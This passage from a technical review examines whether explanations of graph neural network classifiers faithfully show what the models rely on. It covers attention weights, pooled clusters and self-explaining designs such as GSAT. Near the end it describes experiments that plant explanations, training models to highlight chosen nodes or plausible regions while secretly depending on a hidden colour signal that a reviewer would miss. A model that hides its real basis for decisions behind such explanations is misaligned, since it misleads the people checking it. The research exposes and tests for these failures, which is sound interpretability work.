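Even a graph supplied with the data may be unnecessary. *Position* (2025), a critique of graph benchmarks, replaced the original graphs with a fixed, regular pattern of edges unrelated to the task. This pattern did as well as the originals or better in 5 of 9 experiments. *On the Limits of Applying Graph Transformers for Brain Connectome Classification* (2025) reports that the performance of a GNN for brain scans stayed within its margin of error when all the edges were removed. The nodes' features may have been enough. For example, if each region's features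 already list its correlations with every other region, deleting the edges removes no information.

All these comparisons involve retraining, so they show only whether a model *can* do without a particular graph. Researchers can instead change the matrix of a trained classifier. Shuffling the entries within each row is a reasonable way to do this because it preserves the total weight each node receives. Setting the whole matrix to zero could disturb the output simply by making every incoming sum unusually small.

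### Attention on the edges of a given graph

In a graph attention network (GAT), the graph comes with the data and the model learns only how much weight each node gives to each neighbour. The weights differ between layers, and researchers who use them as explanations have usually averaged them across layers. *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this average misrepresents the computation, because an edge's influence depends on its position on the path to the node being classified.

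Their example is a two-layer GAT that classifies node 27. Information from its neighbour, node 40, can cross the edge between them in the last layer, where the edge has a weight of 0.25. It can also cross in the first layer, where the weight is 0.9, and then stay at node 27 through that node's link to itself, which has a weight of 0.25. The edge's influence is the sum over both routes:

0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475

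An edge from node 70 to node 40 might have a weight of 0.9 in both layers. Its average of 0.9 would be higher than the closer edge's 0.575. But in the last layer it would send information only to node 40, too late to reach node 27. Its influence would be 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, less than half that of the closer edge.

To test the method, Shin and colleagues weakened one edge at a time by setting its attention score to zero before the softmax, then recorded how far the model's confidence fell and whether the predicted label changed. They chose this approach because deleting an edge could create a graph unlike the training data, and if they set its final weight to zero, the remaining weights would no longer sum to 1. The table gives the range over seven datasets for two-layer models. GATv2 is a later version of GAT with a more flexible way of computing attention.

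| Edge score | GAT, correlation with fall in confidence | GATv2, correlation with fall in confidence | GAT, AUC for label changes | GATv2, AUC for label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over routes | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0.05 to 0.27 | 0.87 to 0.99 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| Average over layers | 0.08 to 0.37 | −0.06 to 0.06 | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.26 to 0.95 |
| Random | −0.08 to 0.06 | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0.37 to 0.54 | 0.13 to 0.57 |

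For GAT, summing attention over routes is a large improvement, and attention combined this way predicts the effect of an edge well. Shin and colleagues conclude that attention-based GNNs are "highly explainable". That is too broad for GATv2, where the scores are poor predictors of how far the confidence will fall, although they help predict which edges can change the label. The label results are also less certain, because random scores, which should have an AUC near 0.5, had an AUC of 0.13 on one dataset. Very few edges in that dataset probably changed any label.

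The intervention may partly explain the weak GATv2 correlations. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the top edge has a weight of 0.67, and setting its score to zero only reduces the weight to 0.21. If an edge has a negative score, setting that score to zero increases the edge's weight, even though the test is meant to reduce it.

Some of the success with GAT comes from an edge's position on the routes to the target rather than from the attention weights. When Shin and colleagues added up an edge's weights wherever it occurred on a route, without multiplying along the route, the correlation on the Cora citation network was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the full method and 0.18 for the layer average. Applying the full formula to equal attention weights would show how much the learned weights contribute.

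In a graph transformer, a node can attend to any other node, even one the graph doesn't link it to. In *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) multiplied attention matrices across layers and kept only the strongest entries as edges. In models with unrestricted attention, these edges matched the given graph with an F1 below 4% on all seven datasets. On Cora the F1 was 0.1% to 0.4%, while a random graph with the same number of edges would score about 0.1%. Models with a built-in preference for nearby nodes scored 28% to 86%, as expected from the preference alone.

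On some datasets the two designs were about equally accurate, and El and colleagues infer that the designs use different algorithms. In the unrestricted models, nearly all nodes attended strongly to the same few "reference nodes", and the researchers suggest that the models classify a node by comparing it with these. The reference nodes could instead be attention sinks, like the first token in many language models, and contribute very little. The attention pattern alone can't distinguish these explanations, but removing the reference nodes' vectors and measuring the change in accuracy could.

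### Removing edges in order of strength

If the strongest edges matter most, removing them first should change the output sooner than removing edges at random. *A Logic-Based Framework Leveraging Neural Networks* (2019) ran a similar test on a classifier of neurological disorders. The researchers ranked the connections in patients' brain graphs by an importance score derived from the trained network. Removing even a few of the top-ranked connections could strongly affect the classification, while removing those at the bottom made no difference at any stage. This is good evidence for that ranking. But the graphs came from the patients' scans, and the score was calculated from the classifier afterwards, so the result doesn't apply to the entries of a learned adjacency matrix.

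An edge's strength in the data is a poor substitute for such a score. The edges of a brain graph are usually correlations between the signals of two regions, and *Interpretable Sparsification of Brain Graphs* (2023) warns that keeping only the strongest ones may retain edges that are unimportant for the classification. For example, two neighbouring regions may be highly correlated both in people with the disorder and in people without it.

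*SpaRG* (2024) trains a classifier of brain scans to work with a small subset of connections and reports its accuracy at different levels of occlusion. With a coarse map of 64 brain regions, most methods of removing connections improved accuracy on scans from the hospitals used in training, but only SpaRG also improved it on scans from other sites. A small set of connections can evidently be enough for a classifier trained to use it. The researchers then inspected the selected connections by eye, which can show only whether they look plausible.

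When several layers share the same matrix, removing an edge from one layer is different from removing it from all of them. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, prove that in a GNN without non-linear steps, removing an edge from a single layer changes the output by exactly the amount calculated from its gradient. This no longer holds when researchers remove the edge from all layers at once. Suppose a signal of 5 travels from node a to node b in one layer and returns in the next, and a single learned number ω sets the strength in both directions. The returning signal is 5ω². At ω = 1, removing the edge lowers it by 5, but the gradient is 10. A ranking by gradient would overstate this edge compared with one that the signal crosses only once, so a researcher who wants to know the effect of removing an edge has to remove it and run the model again.

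## Do pooled clusters and node scores show what a graph classifier relies on?

DiffPool learns to group nodes into clusters as it condenses a graph. Ying and colleagues claimed that these clusters match real communities, based on coloured pictures of collaboration graphs. As evidence that the clusters help, they reported that accuracy was an average of 6.3 percentage points higher than with a GNN that averages all nodes. Neither the pictures nor the accuracy gain shows that the trained classifier recognises a graph by its communities.

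One of their own comparisons is a reason for caution. They replaced the learned clusters with clusters from a standard algorithm that doesn't use the class labels. The learned clusters did better on four of five datasets, by 0.6 to 5.2 points, but on the collaboration graphs, the dataset shown in the pictures, they reached only 75.5%, compared with 82.1% for the standard algorithm.

### Clusters of unconnected nodes

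Mesquita, Souza and Kaski (2020), in *Rethinking pooling in graph neural networks*, tested whether a classifier needs sensible clusters. They took Graclus, an algorithm that groups connected nodes, and applied it to the complement of each graph, which has an edge wherever the original has none. It therefore grouped nodes that were not connected in the original graph. On NCI1, a set of chemical compounds labelled by their activity against lung cancer, classifiers averaged 80.2% accuracy over 20 runs with these clusters and 80.1% with normal ones.

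They then replaced learned cluster memberships with random numbers, drawn before training and never updated. On each of four datasets, at least one of three kinds of random membership gave better average results than DiffPool's learned ones. Random memberships also did as well as the learned ones in the graph memory network (GMN), which assigns nodes by their similarity to learned reference vectors. A GNN that used no clusters and averaged all the nodes at the end reached 79.7% on NCI1.

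DiffPool's training includes a term that makes its clusters clearer by rewarding it for keeping linked nodes together. Mesquita and colleagues also made this term a thousand times stronger on two datasets, and the classifier's error on the prediction task hardly changed. A developer can therefore make the clusters clearer without improving the classifier's predictions.

They explain that message passing makes nodes so alike after a few rounds that it hardly matters which nodes go into which cluster. In the three-node chain a–b–c from the first section, the nodes have values 1, 2 and 5 and memberships (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.9), so the two clusters receive 3.0 and 5.0. If a and c swap memberships, the clusters receive 6.2 and 1.8. But if earlier layers have smoothed the values to 2.6, 2.7 and 2.7, the clusters receive 4.77 and 3.23 before the swap and 4.85 and 3.15 after it. The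 link between the clusters has a strength of 1.0 either way, so the later layers get almost the same input.

Pictures of the node vectors in three molecules fit this account for both the ordinary and random versions of DiffPool and GMN. As a further check, Mesquita and colleagues left only one message-passing layer before the pooling so that the nodes stayed more distinct. The table gives accuracy on NCI1 and on handwritten digits converted to graphs.

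| Clusters | NCI1, one layer | NCI1, several layers | Digits, one layer | Digits, several layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graclus, connected nodes | 76.6% | 80.1% | 89.1% | 94.3% |
| Graclus, unconnected nodes | 74.2% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 94.5% |
| DiffPool, learned | 71.3% | 76.9% | 66.6% | 89.6% |
| DiffPool, random | 72.8% | 76.8% | 66.4% | 89.4% |
| GMN, learned | 77.1% | 80.2% | 87.4% | 92.4% |
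| GMN, random | 76.4% | 80.2% | 90.0% | 94.0% |

With one layer, grouping unconnected nodes lowered performance by 2.4 points on NCI1 and 8.1 on the digits, so the choice of clusters can matter when node vectors differ. But DiffPool's learned clusters did no better than random ones with one layer too, so similar node vectors can't be the whole explanation there. DiffPool may have failed to learn useful clusters even when they could have helped.

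### What retraining leaves open

Mesquita and colleagues trained a new network for each kind of cluster, so their results have the same limit as Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform attention weights. A classifier can be accurate on these tasks without good clusters, but a trained DiffPool model might still depend on the clusters it has.

Suppose a classifier labels the chain a–b–c positive if the first cluster's value is more than 4. With the unsmoothed values, swapping the memberships of a and c raises that value from 3.0 to 6.2 and reverses the decision, so this classifier relies on its clusters. A second classifier, trained with the swapped memberships from the start, could learn a different threshold and be just as accurate.

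The similarity of the node vectors is more direct evidence because it comes from trained models. If all the nodes in a trained DiffPool model have nearly identical vectors, moving them between clusters should have little effect on the output. But a small difference can still change the predicted class when the decision is close, and a picture of three molecules isn't enough to rule that out.

### A task where bad clusters do harm

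Bianchi and Lachi (2023), in *The expressive power of pooling in Graph Neural Networks*, object that Mesquita and colleagues chose only methods that keep the necessary information even with random clusters. If each node's memberships sum to 1, the cluster values add up to the sum of the node values. In the chain, 3.0 + 5.0 and 6.2 + 1.8 both equal 8. Bianchi and Lachi prove that pooling therefore keeps two graphs distinguishable if their node vectors have different sums, whatever the clusters.

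Random clusters scramble the smaller graph that pooling produces, but this matters only if the layers after pooling need that graph's structure. Bianchi and Lachi argue that in many benchmarks the deciding pattern is a small group of atoms that the first layers have already detected.

They therefore built a dataset, EXPWL1, on which the layer after pooling has to contribute to the classification. Its 3,000 graphs represent logical formulas, and the classifier must tell which formulas can be true. Most of the models had two message-passing layers, then a pooling step that usually removed about 90% of the nodes, then one more layer.

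| Pooling | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.3% |
| Six clustering methods, including DiffPool | 97.0% to 100% |
| Clusters of unconnected nodes | 91.9% |
| Random cluster memberships | 91.7% |
| Four methods that keep the highest-scoring nodes | 63.2% to 83.5% |
| Nodes kept at random | 62.8% |

This refutes the claim that clusters never matter. It gives weaker support for reading clusters as explanations, since random memberships still gave almost 92% and a model without clusters did as well as nearly all the others. Bianchi and Lachi also retrained every model. The learned node scores look particularly poor. Top-k, the simplest of the four methods that use them, averaged 67.9%, only five points above a random choice of nodes, and its results varied widely between runs.

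The differences also depend on the rest of the network. In a later benchmark, *Torch Geometric Pool* (Abate, Marisca and Bianchi, 2025), Top-k reached 91% on the same dataset. MinCut, a clustering method that had scored 98.8%, fell to 92%, about what random memberships scored in the earlier experiment.

### Collapsed clusters

Learned clusters may also do no better than random ones because the pooling method barely separates the nodes. Duval and Malliaros (2022), in *Higher-order Clustering and Pooling for Graph Neural Networks*, observed that DiffPool and MinCut often put most nodes into a few clusters when they learn to classify graphs. Random pooling beat DiffPool on six of the paper's eight datasets. The paper's own method, HoscPool, which tries to keep triangles of linked nodes together, beat random pooling on all eight, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. Learned clusters can therefore do better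 than random ones, although these models too were retrained for each comparison.

*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case. In its Grid task, a classifier has to detect whether a graph contains a three-by-three grid of nodes, as half of the 1,000 graphs do. A classifier with a DiffPool layer and two clusters was right 98% of the time. In the graphs the researchers inspected, nearly all nodes belonged almost entirely to the same cluster, and only a few were split between the two.

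If every node belongs to one cluster, pooling is a sum over the graph, and the memberships give the later layers no information about where the grid is. This is better evidence than a retraining experiment because it concerns the working classifier's own clusters. That classifier must have recognised the grid almost entirely from the node vectors. On all four artificial tasks, the average over clusters of how firmly nodes belong to them was at the level expected from a complete collapse.

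### Good communities and good classification

DiffPool and similar methods can't separate distant nodes with identical vectors, such as two carbon atoms at opposite ends of a symmetrical molecule. Von Pichowski, Scholtes and colleagues (2026) show in *The Role of Node Features in Graph Pooling* that this often prevents their clusters from matching communities, because nodes with similar features are scattered across the graph.

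Normalised mutual information measures how well two groupings match, from 0 for unrelated groupings to 1 for identical ones. With two message-passing layers, MinCut's clusters on the Mutag dataset's molecules scored 0.52 against communities found from the bonds alone. Adding positional encodings, numbers that describe where a node sits in the graph, raised the score to 0.74.

Better clusters did not always improve classification. On Mutag and a set of Reddit discussions, pooling beat a model without it, and positional encodings usually raised accuracy further. On a protein dataset and a film dataset, the model without pooling did better than ordinary pooling, and the encodings often lowered accuracy even as they improved the clusters. Von Pichowski and colleagues conclude that pooling suits only some datasets. Three of the same researchers had reported in *MDL-Pool* (2024) that pooling consistently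 beat a model without it.

The benchmark by Abate and colleagues separates clustering from classification more clearly. They first trained clustering methods without class labels. On a simulated graph with five communities, DMoN reached a normalised mutual information of 0.99 and DiffPool reached 0.61. When they used the same methods inside graph classifiers, both averaged 77% on NCI1, and DMoN was only one point ahead on the Reddit discussions.

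The choice of pooling method mattered a great deal elsewhere. On Multipartite, an artificial ten-class dataset, accuracy ranged from 10%, which is chance, with Graclus to 66% with EigenPool. No method was best everywhere, as *Graph Pooling by Local Cluster Selection* (2024) also found. *A Comprehensive Graph Pooling Benchmark* (2024), which compares 17 methods on 28 datasets, reports that methods that cluster nodes are more robust than those that drop them. These results are useful for choosing a method, but a method can raise accuracy by preserving information even if its clusters are not the reasons for any prediction.

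Readers can also wrongly dismiss a cluster because it looks implausible. A cluster that gathers the same kind of atom from all over a molecule doesn't look like a community, but a classifier could use it to count those atoms. The scattered colours would then accurately show how the classifier works.

### Node scores with known correct answers

Top-k and similar methods score individual nodes, so one check is whether those scores are correct. *Understanding Attention and Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* (Knyazev, Taylor and Amer, 2019) does this with three tasks for which the correct scores can be defined. In COLORS, the model counts the green nodes in a graph, so only green nodes should score above zero. In TRIANGLES, it counts triangles, and a node's correct score is proportional to the number of triangles it belongs to. In MNIST-75SP, it recognises a handwritten digit from at most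 75 small regions of the image. Black regions should score zero, and all other regions should have equal scores.

They compared learned attention with the effect of deleting one node at a time. For the deletions they used separate models without node attention. If y is the prediction for the whole graph and y_i the prediction without node i, the deletion score is

α_i = |y_i − y| / Σ_j |y_j − y|

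The table gives the AUC for ranking relevant nodes above irrelevant ones, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover different network designs.

| Source of the node scores | COLORS | TRIANGLES | MNIST-75SP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting one node at a time | 0.99–1.00 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.71–0.72 |
| Attention learned from class labels only | 0.67–0.79 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.52–0.78 |
| Attention trained on the correct scores | 1.00 | 0.76–0.97 | 0.99–1.00 |
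| Attention trained on deletion scores | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

Attention learned from labels alone was mediocre even at finding green nodes. In 100 runs on COLORS, it usually became accurate only if its random starting values already favoured green. Knyazev and colleagues explain that a node's attention weight also scales the training signal that passes through that node. A relevant node that starts with a tiny weight therefore has little effect on what the network learns, and the initial error reinforces itself.

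These numbers measure whether attention is correct for the *task*, not whether it is faithful to the model. If a model attends to red nodes and so miscounts the green ones, its attention is incorrect but describes its behaviour accurately. Accuracy on COLORS graphs larger than those in training suggests that this happened. Models that learned attention from labels were right only 11% to 17% of the time, compared with 39% to 96% for models whose attention was trained on the correct scores. If the models had ignored their attention weights, correcting those weights should not have helped so much.

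On graphs of the usual size, however, one Top-k model counted the green nodes with 99.6% accuracy, although the AUC of its node scores over all the test graphs was only 0.75. Someone looking at those scores would have expected many more mistakes. Knyazev and colleagues list a setting for Top-k on this task that keeps every node, so later layers could compensate for badly distributed weights.

The last row of the table comes from their training recipe, which needs no correct answers:

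1. Train a model without node attention.
2. Delete each node of each training graph in turn and compute the deletion scores.
3. Train a second model with attention, adding a penalty when its attention differs from those scores.

Training attention on deletion scores raised accuracy from 11% to 73% on large COLORS graphs that also contained unfamiliar colours. On protein and collaboration graphs, where nobody knows the correct scores, it added 0.6 to 2.4 points. The digit result seems suspiciously high, because attention reached 0.97 after learning from deletion scores that had reached only about 0.72. Knyazev and colleagues found it useful to set the target weight of dark regions to zero in this kind of training too. This supplies part of the correct answer and probably explains some of the improvement.

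The recipe makes the second model's attention resemble the *first* model's sensitivity to deletions. The second model also drops the nodes with low scores. In COLORS it does this before any message passing, so it can't have used the dropped nodes. In the other two tasks it drops nodes after they have already passed information to their neighbours, so it may still have used them.

### Scores for whole clusters

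The Subgraph Concept Network of Magister and colleagues divides a graph into overlapping clusters and computes a vector for each one. It turns each vector into an importance score between 0 and 1, then predicts the class from the list of scores.

A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a cluster is important. In one graph from a task with two motifs, a grid and a house, the cluster containing both motifs scored 0.76, while clusters of background nodes scored 0.55 to 0.74. The last layer multiplies the scores by trained weights, so a lower score can contribute more. For example, a score of 0.76 with a weight of 0.5 would contribute 0.38, while a score of 0.55 with a weight of 3 would contribute 1.65. A cluster that scores 0.74 in every graph contributes a constant, which can't help tell the classes apart. Magister and colleagues acknowledge that the design doesn't ensure that important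 clusters get high scores rather than scores near 0.

The clusters were tested by training a decision tree to predict the class from them. On the Grid task, the tree was right 61.6% of the time when it received only the clusters' concepts (simplified versions of their vectors), and 97.6% when it also received the importance scores. The scores evidently contain most of the usable information about the class. But the network mixed each node's vector with its neighbours' vectors before forming any clusters, so one cluster's score may reflect a grid that lies partly in another cluster.

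Their clusters are much more distinct than DiffPool's. The training objective rewards this distinctness, with separate terms for firm memberships, connected clusters, using all the clusters and treating similar nodes alike across graphs.

### A decisive test

To find out whether a trained classifier relies on its clusters, a researcher has to change the clusters while keeping the trained parameters fixed. A good way is to shuffle the rows of the assignment matrix among the nodes of a graph, as in the small example of swapping a and c in the chain. This preserves each cluster's total membership and the mix of firm and loose assignments, but changes which node has which assignment. If the predictions stay the same over many shuffles and many graphs, they don't depend on the cluster assignments that the colours in the picture show. In a collapsed model the rows are nearly identical, so the shuffle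 would correctly show no reliance.

An importance score needs a different intervention. One example to follow is *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025), which computes Fidelity+ and Fidelity− for the subgraphs identified as critical in an explanation and uses the difference between the two as the overall result. For a cluster score, the researcher would compare the highest-scoring cluster with random groups of the same number of nodes. In a Subgraph Concept Network, the researcher could also replace one cluster's score with its average over the training graphs to see whether that score affected a particular prediction.

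Removing a cluster can't replace shuffling the memberships, because it also removes the cluster's nodes. Deleting the grid from a Grid graph should change the prediction even in the DiffPool model that put nearly everything into one cluster. If deleting a cluster's nodes changes the output but shuffling the memberships doesn't, the classifier relies on those nodes but not on their grouping.

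## Are graph classifiers that are built to explain themselves faithful?

Developers introduced attention, learned graphs and cluster pooling mainly to improve predictions, and people read explanations into the weights afterwards. In a self-explainable GNN, the explanation is part of the design. One part of the model, the selector e, picks a subgraph from the input graph G. A second part, the classifier g, computes the label from that subgraph:

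f(G) = g(e(G))

The selector gives each node or edge a score between 0 and 1. The explanation is the set of nodes or edges whose scores pass a threshold or rank among the top k. The selector and the classifier are trained together.

The argument for trusting graph classifiers that are built to explain themselves is the same one researchers made earlier for text classifiers with a selector and a predictor. The classifier receives only the highlighted subgraph, so the design seems to rule out a false explanation.

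### How GSAT selects a subgraph

Miao, Liu and Li (2022), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*, proposed GSAT, which later studies often use as a representative model. It works in four steps:

1. A GNN computes a vector for every node of the full graph.
2. For each edge, a small network turns the vectors at its two ends into a probability p.
3. During training, a random draw keeps the edge with probability p and drops it otherwise.
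4. The same GNN processes the thinned graph, and a final layer predicts the class.

The training loss is the prediction error plus β times a penalty, which is a sum over all edges:

penalty = Σ [p ln(p / r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − r))]

The number r is a default probability, usually 0.7. The penalty for an edge is 0 at p = 0.7, 0.36 at p = 1 and 1.20 at p = 0, so it pushes every edge towards being present 70% of the time. An edge that is missing from 30% of the training passes is unreliable evidence, so the prediction error pushes the probabilities of useful edges towards 1, and these edges form the explanation.

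Miao and colleagues don't limit the size of the explanation, because the part of a molecule that determines a property may be a single chlorine atom or a large group of carbon atoms. Removing the random draws hurt the explanations more than removing the penalty did.

One benchmark labels molecules by whether they cause mutations and treats two chemical groups, NO₂ and NH₂, as the correct explanation. GSAT ranked the edges in these groups above other edges with an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.910 for the best competing method. On handwritten digits converted to graphs, the AUC was 0.834, compared with 0.731. The selection step did not reduce accuracy on the digits. GSAT classified 96.2% of them correctly, compared with 95.7% for the same GNN without that step.

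### An answer passed on in code

The design also has the weakness that Jacovi and Goldberg illustrated with the "Iran" review. The selector receives the whole input, so it can predict the label itself and pass on only a signal for that label.

Azzolin and colleagues built an artificial dataset, RBGV, to show how unfaithful such a classifier's explanations can be. Each graph has a varying number of red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node that are connected to nothing. A graph is positive if it has more blue nodes than red ones. In their example model, a selector compares the two counts and highlights the violet node if there are more blue nodes, and the green node otherwise. The classifier then outputs "positive" for violet and "negative" for green.

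For a graph with 30 red and 41 blue nodes, the selector highlights the violet node and the classifier correctly outputs "positive". Every graph has a violet node, so its presence can't separate positive graphs from negative ones. The decision depended on the 71 red and blue nodes, none of which appear in the explanation. A reader would wrongly conclude that the violet node made the graph positive.

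Azzolin and colleagues call this a degenerate explanation because it encodes the predicted label but doesn't show how the model computed it. Green and violet could also swap roles without losing accuracy, so two perfectly accurate models could highlight opposite nodes in every graph.

The original argument for trusting the design is correct about the classifier g, which depends only on the highlighted node, so the explanation is faithful to g. But the reader wants to know about the whole model f, and here the selector determines f's prediction.

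In GSAT, the classifier receives more than the highlighted part of the graph. An edge with a probability of 0.7 is outside the explanation but still reaches the classifier in most training passes. The random draws also remove only edges, so the features of all nodes stay in the input.

### Why the training objective allows it

Azzolin and colleagues prove that a coded solution can be optimal for five self-explainable GNNs: GSAT, LRI, CAL, GMT-lin and SMGNN. Their theorem has these conditions:

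- A fixed rule determines the correct label of every graph.
- For each class there is a different node that occurs in every graph, as the green and violet nodes do. Together these nodes form an "anchor set".
- The selector's scores take only two values, one for highlighted nodes and one for all others.
- The explanation contains at least one node.

Under these conditions, some selector and classifier reach the lowest possible expected loss while highlighting nothing but anchor nodes.

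The proof adds up the terms of the loss. The prediction error is zero because the selector always signals the correct label. In the version of GSAT that scores nodes, a node at the default r adds nothing to the penalty and a highlighted node adds ln(1/r), before multiplying by the penalty's weight. At least one node must be highlighted, so the penalty is smallest when exactly one is. SMGNN penalises the average score, which is also lowest when only one node is highlighted. CAL doesn't penalise size, but the coded solution reduces each of its three loss terms to zero.

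A faithful explanation would incur a larger penalty. In the graph with 30 red and 41 blue nodes, 31 of the blue nodes are enough to guarantee a positive label, since they outnumber the red nodes whatever else is deleted. With r = 0.7, highlighting those 31 nodes incurs a penalty of about 11, compared with 0.36 for the violet node. The penalty is supposed to keep explanations short, but here it favors using the violet node as a code for the label.

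Few real datasets contain suitable nodes in every graph, so Azzolin and colleagues also prove a more general version in which the signals can be subgraphs and can differ between graphs. Each class needs its own set of signals, and every graph must contain at least one from its class's set. If the signals are no larger than the correct explanation, the coded solution's loss is no higher than the correct explanation's. Both theorems show that the objective permits a code, but they don't show that training will find one.

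Miao and colleagues had claimed that GSAT has "guaranteed interpretability", which seems to contradict this. Their proof concerns an idealised version of the objective:

I(G_S; Y) − β I(G_S; G)

Here G_S is the selected subgraph, Y is the label, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. They assume that some subgraph determines the label, apart from independent noise, and that the label in turn determines the subgraph. They then show that selecting this subgraph maximises the objective for any β between 0 and 1.

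However, a selection that merely acts as a code for the label can also maximise the objective. Suppose half the graphs contain a house-shaped motif, the other half contain a ring of five nodes, and the motif determines the label. Selecting the motif provides one bit of information about the label and one bit about the graph, so the objective equals 1 − β. If every graph also has a green node and a violet node, selecting the green node for one class and the violet node for the other gives the same value. The theorem shows that the correct subgraph maximises the objective, but not that it is the only subgraph that does.

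### Trivial explanations

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) gave an earlier, more favourable analysis because it assumed more about the classifier. It assumed that the classifier labels a subgraph by the same correct rule that applies to full graphs, which rules out arbitrary codes. It also assumed perfect accuracy and two-valued scores. Under these assumptions, the losses of GSAT and several similar models are minimal exactly when every explanation is *trivial*, meaning a smallest subgraph with the same label as the whole graph.

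For some tasks, a user would want a trivial explanation. If a graph is positive because it contains a house, the smallest positive subgraph is the house. Adding back any other part of the graph leaves the house in place, so the label can't change. The paper proves this for every rule that only requires something to be present.

For other rules, a trivial explanation can leave out most of what matters. For example, one classifier might check whether a graph has at least one edge, and another whether every node has an edge. Both label a triangle positive, and any single edge is a trivial explanation for both. A user who saw only their explanations of positive graphs couldn't tell the two classifiers apart. Two edges would be more informative for the second classifier, because they connect all three nodes and so keep the label positive even if the third edge is removed.

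Negative predictions can be even harder to interpret. If a graph has two linked nodes and one isolated node, the second classifier labels it negative because of the isolated node. But the classifier would also label any of the three nodes negative on its own, so all three are equally valid trivial explanations.

A trivial explanation may also be unnecessary for the prediction. If the rule is "at least one edge" and the graph has twenty, deleting the highlighted edge doesn't change the prediction. The same redundancy made it hard to test the maps of tissue slides with two lesions.

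### Planting an explanation

Azzolin and colleagues next tested whether a developer could produce degenerate explanations deliberately, as Pruthi and colleagues had done with attention in text. They chose in advance which nodes the models should highlight for each class. They then trained the models on the usual classification error plus a term that pushed the scores of those nodes towards 1 and all other scores towards 0, and switched off the models' own penalties on explanations.

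They attacked GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. DIR always highlights a fixed share of the graph, so the theorem doesn't cover it. On RBGV, the planted explanation was the green or violet node. On digit graphs (MNISTsp), it was a pair of background regions whose position stood for the digit. On molecules (MUTAG), it was the hydrogen atoms for one class and the carbon atoms for the other. On sentences labelled by sentiment (SST2P), it was a comma or a full stop, and the researchers had added both to every sentence as isolated nodes.

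The table's last column shows how well the model's explanations match the planted ones, as an F1 score calculated on correctly classified graphs.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, attacked | Match (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| RBGV | DIR | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
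| MNISTsp | DIR | 41.8% | 94.7% | 96.3% |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 89.9% | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | 79.6% | 95.0% |
| MUTAG | DIR | 76.1% | 77.5% | 92.6% |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 79.2% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | 82.6% | 97.2% |
| SST2P | DIR | 84.3% | 82.3% | 95.8% |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.1% | 82.8% | 59.2% |

No model lost more than two percentage points of accuracy, and eleven of the twelve produced the planted explanations almost perfectly. The exception was SMGNN on SST2P, where the test sentences are much shorter than the training sentences. Its F1 was 96.5% on validation sentences of the usual length. Even on the short sentences, the punctuation marks consistently scored close to the maximum, but some other words received some credit too.

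The attack greatly improved DIR and SMGNN on the digits. Azzolin and colleagues suggest that encoding the label in the explanation can help a model learn. A simpler reason may be that the extra training term trains the selector to highlight specific background regions for each digit, and therefore to recognise the digits. The attacked models could also train for up to 1,500 passes through the data, compared with 200 for the ordinary ones.

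Models can also be trained to give sensible-looking explanations that omit what they rely on. In another experiment, Azzolin and colleagues gave two corner regions of each digit image a colour that revealed the label, as a stand-in for a protected attribute such as gender. They trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and its immediate surroundings. Both models highlighted this area with an F1 of about 99% and classified almost every image correctly. When the researchers gave the corners the colour of a different class, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN, which shows that both models depended on the corner colour.

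Accuracy also fell to about 9% when the researchers blacked out the digit and left the colours alone. They conclude that the models rely heavily on both the digit and the colours. But a model that relied heavily on the digit's shape should still classify some images correctly when the colour is misleading, and an accuracy of 0.1% is far below the 10% expected from guessing. The digit's regions may have served mainly to carry the selector's signal, and blacking them out would then have removed that signal rather than the evidence.

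A reviewer who compared these explanations with the digits would have approved nearly all of them. The AUC scores that Miao and colleagues report for GSAT measure the same kind of agreement, so they can't rule out that the classifier secretly relies on something else. The attack requires control over training, but a company that sells access to its own model has that control.

### Degenerate explanations without an attacker

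Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three models with their normal objectives. The table gives average accuracy and describes the explanations they inspected, in most cases from a single training run. It leaves out DIR on the digits and molecules, where DIR classified poorly.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | What the explanations highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0% | About one red node in negative graphs, one blue node in positive graphs |
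| RBGV | DIR | 98.0% | The violet node in negative graphs, about one blue node in positive graphs |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9% | The green and violet nodes in negative graphs, nothing in positive graphs |
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7% | The digit and some background |
| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8% | Background |
| MUTAG | GSAT | 80.6% | Individual atoms, often carbon or nitrogen |
| MUTAG | SMGNN | 77.9% | Individual atoms, often carbon or hydrogen |
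| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0% | The whole sentence |
| SST2P | DIR | 82.5% | The comma and full stop for one class, often words like "the" for the other |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0% | Emotional words |

The contrast is clearest on the digit images. GSAT's scores ranked the digit above the background with an AUC of 0.825. SMGNN's AUC was 0.432, slightly worse than chance, although it classified 86.8% of the images correctly. Azzolin and colleagues' sufficiency test, EST, rejected 99.5% of SMGNN's explanations and only 2.4% of GSAT's. SMGNN must have used the digits to be so accurate, but its explanations highlighted background.

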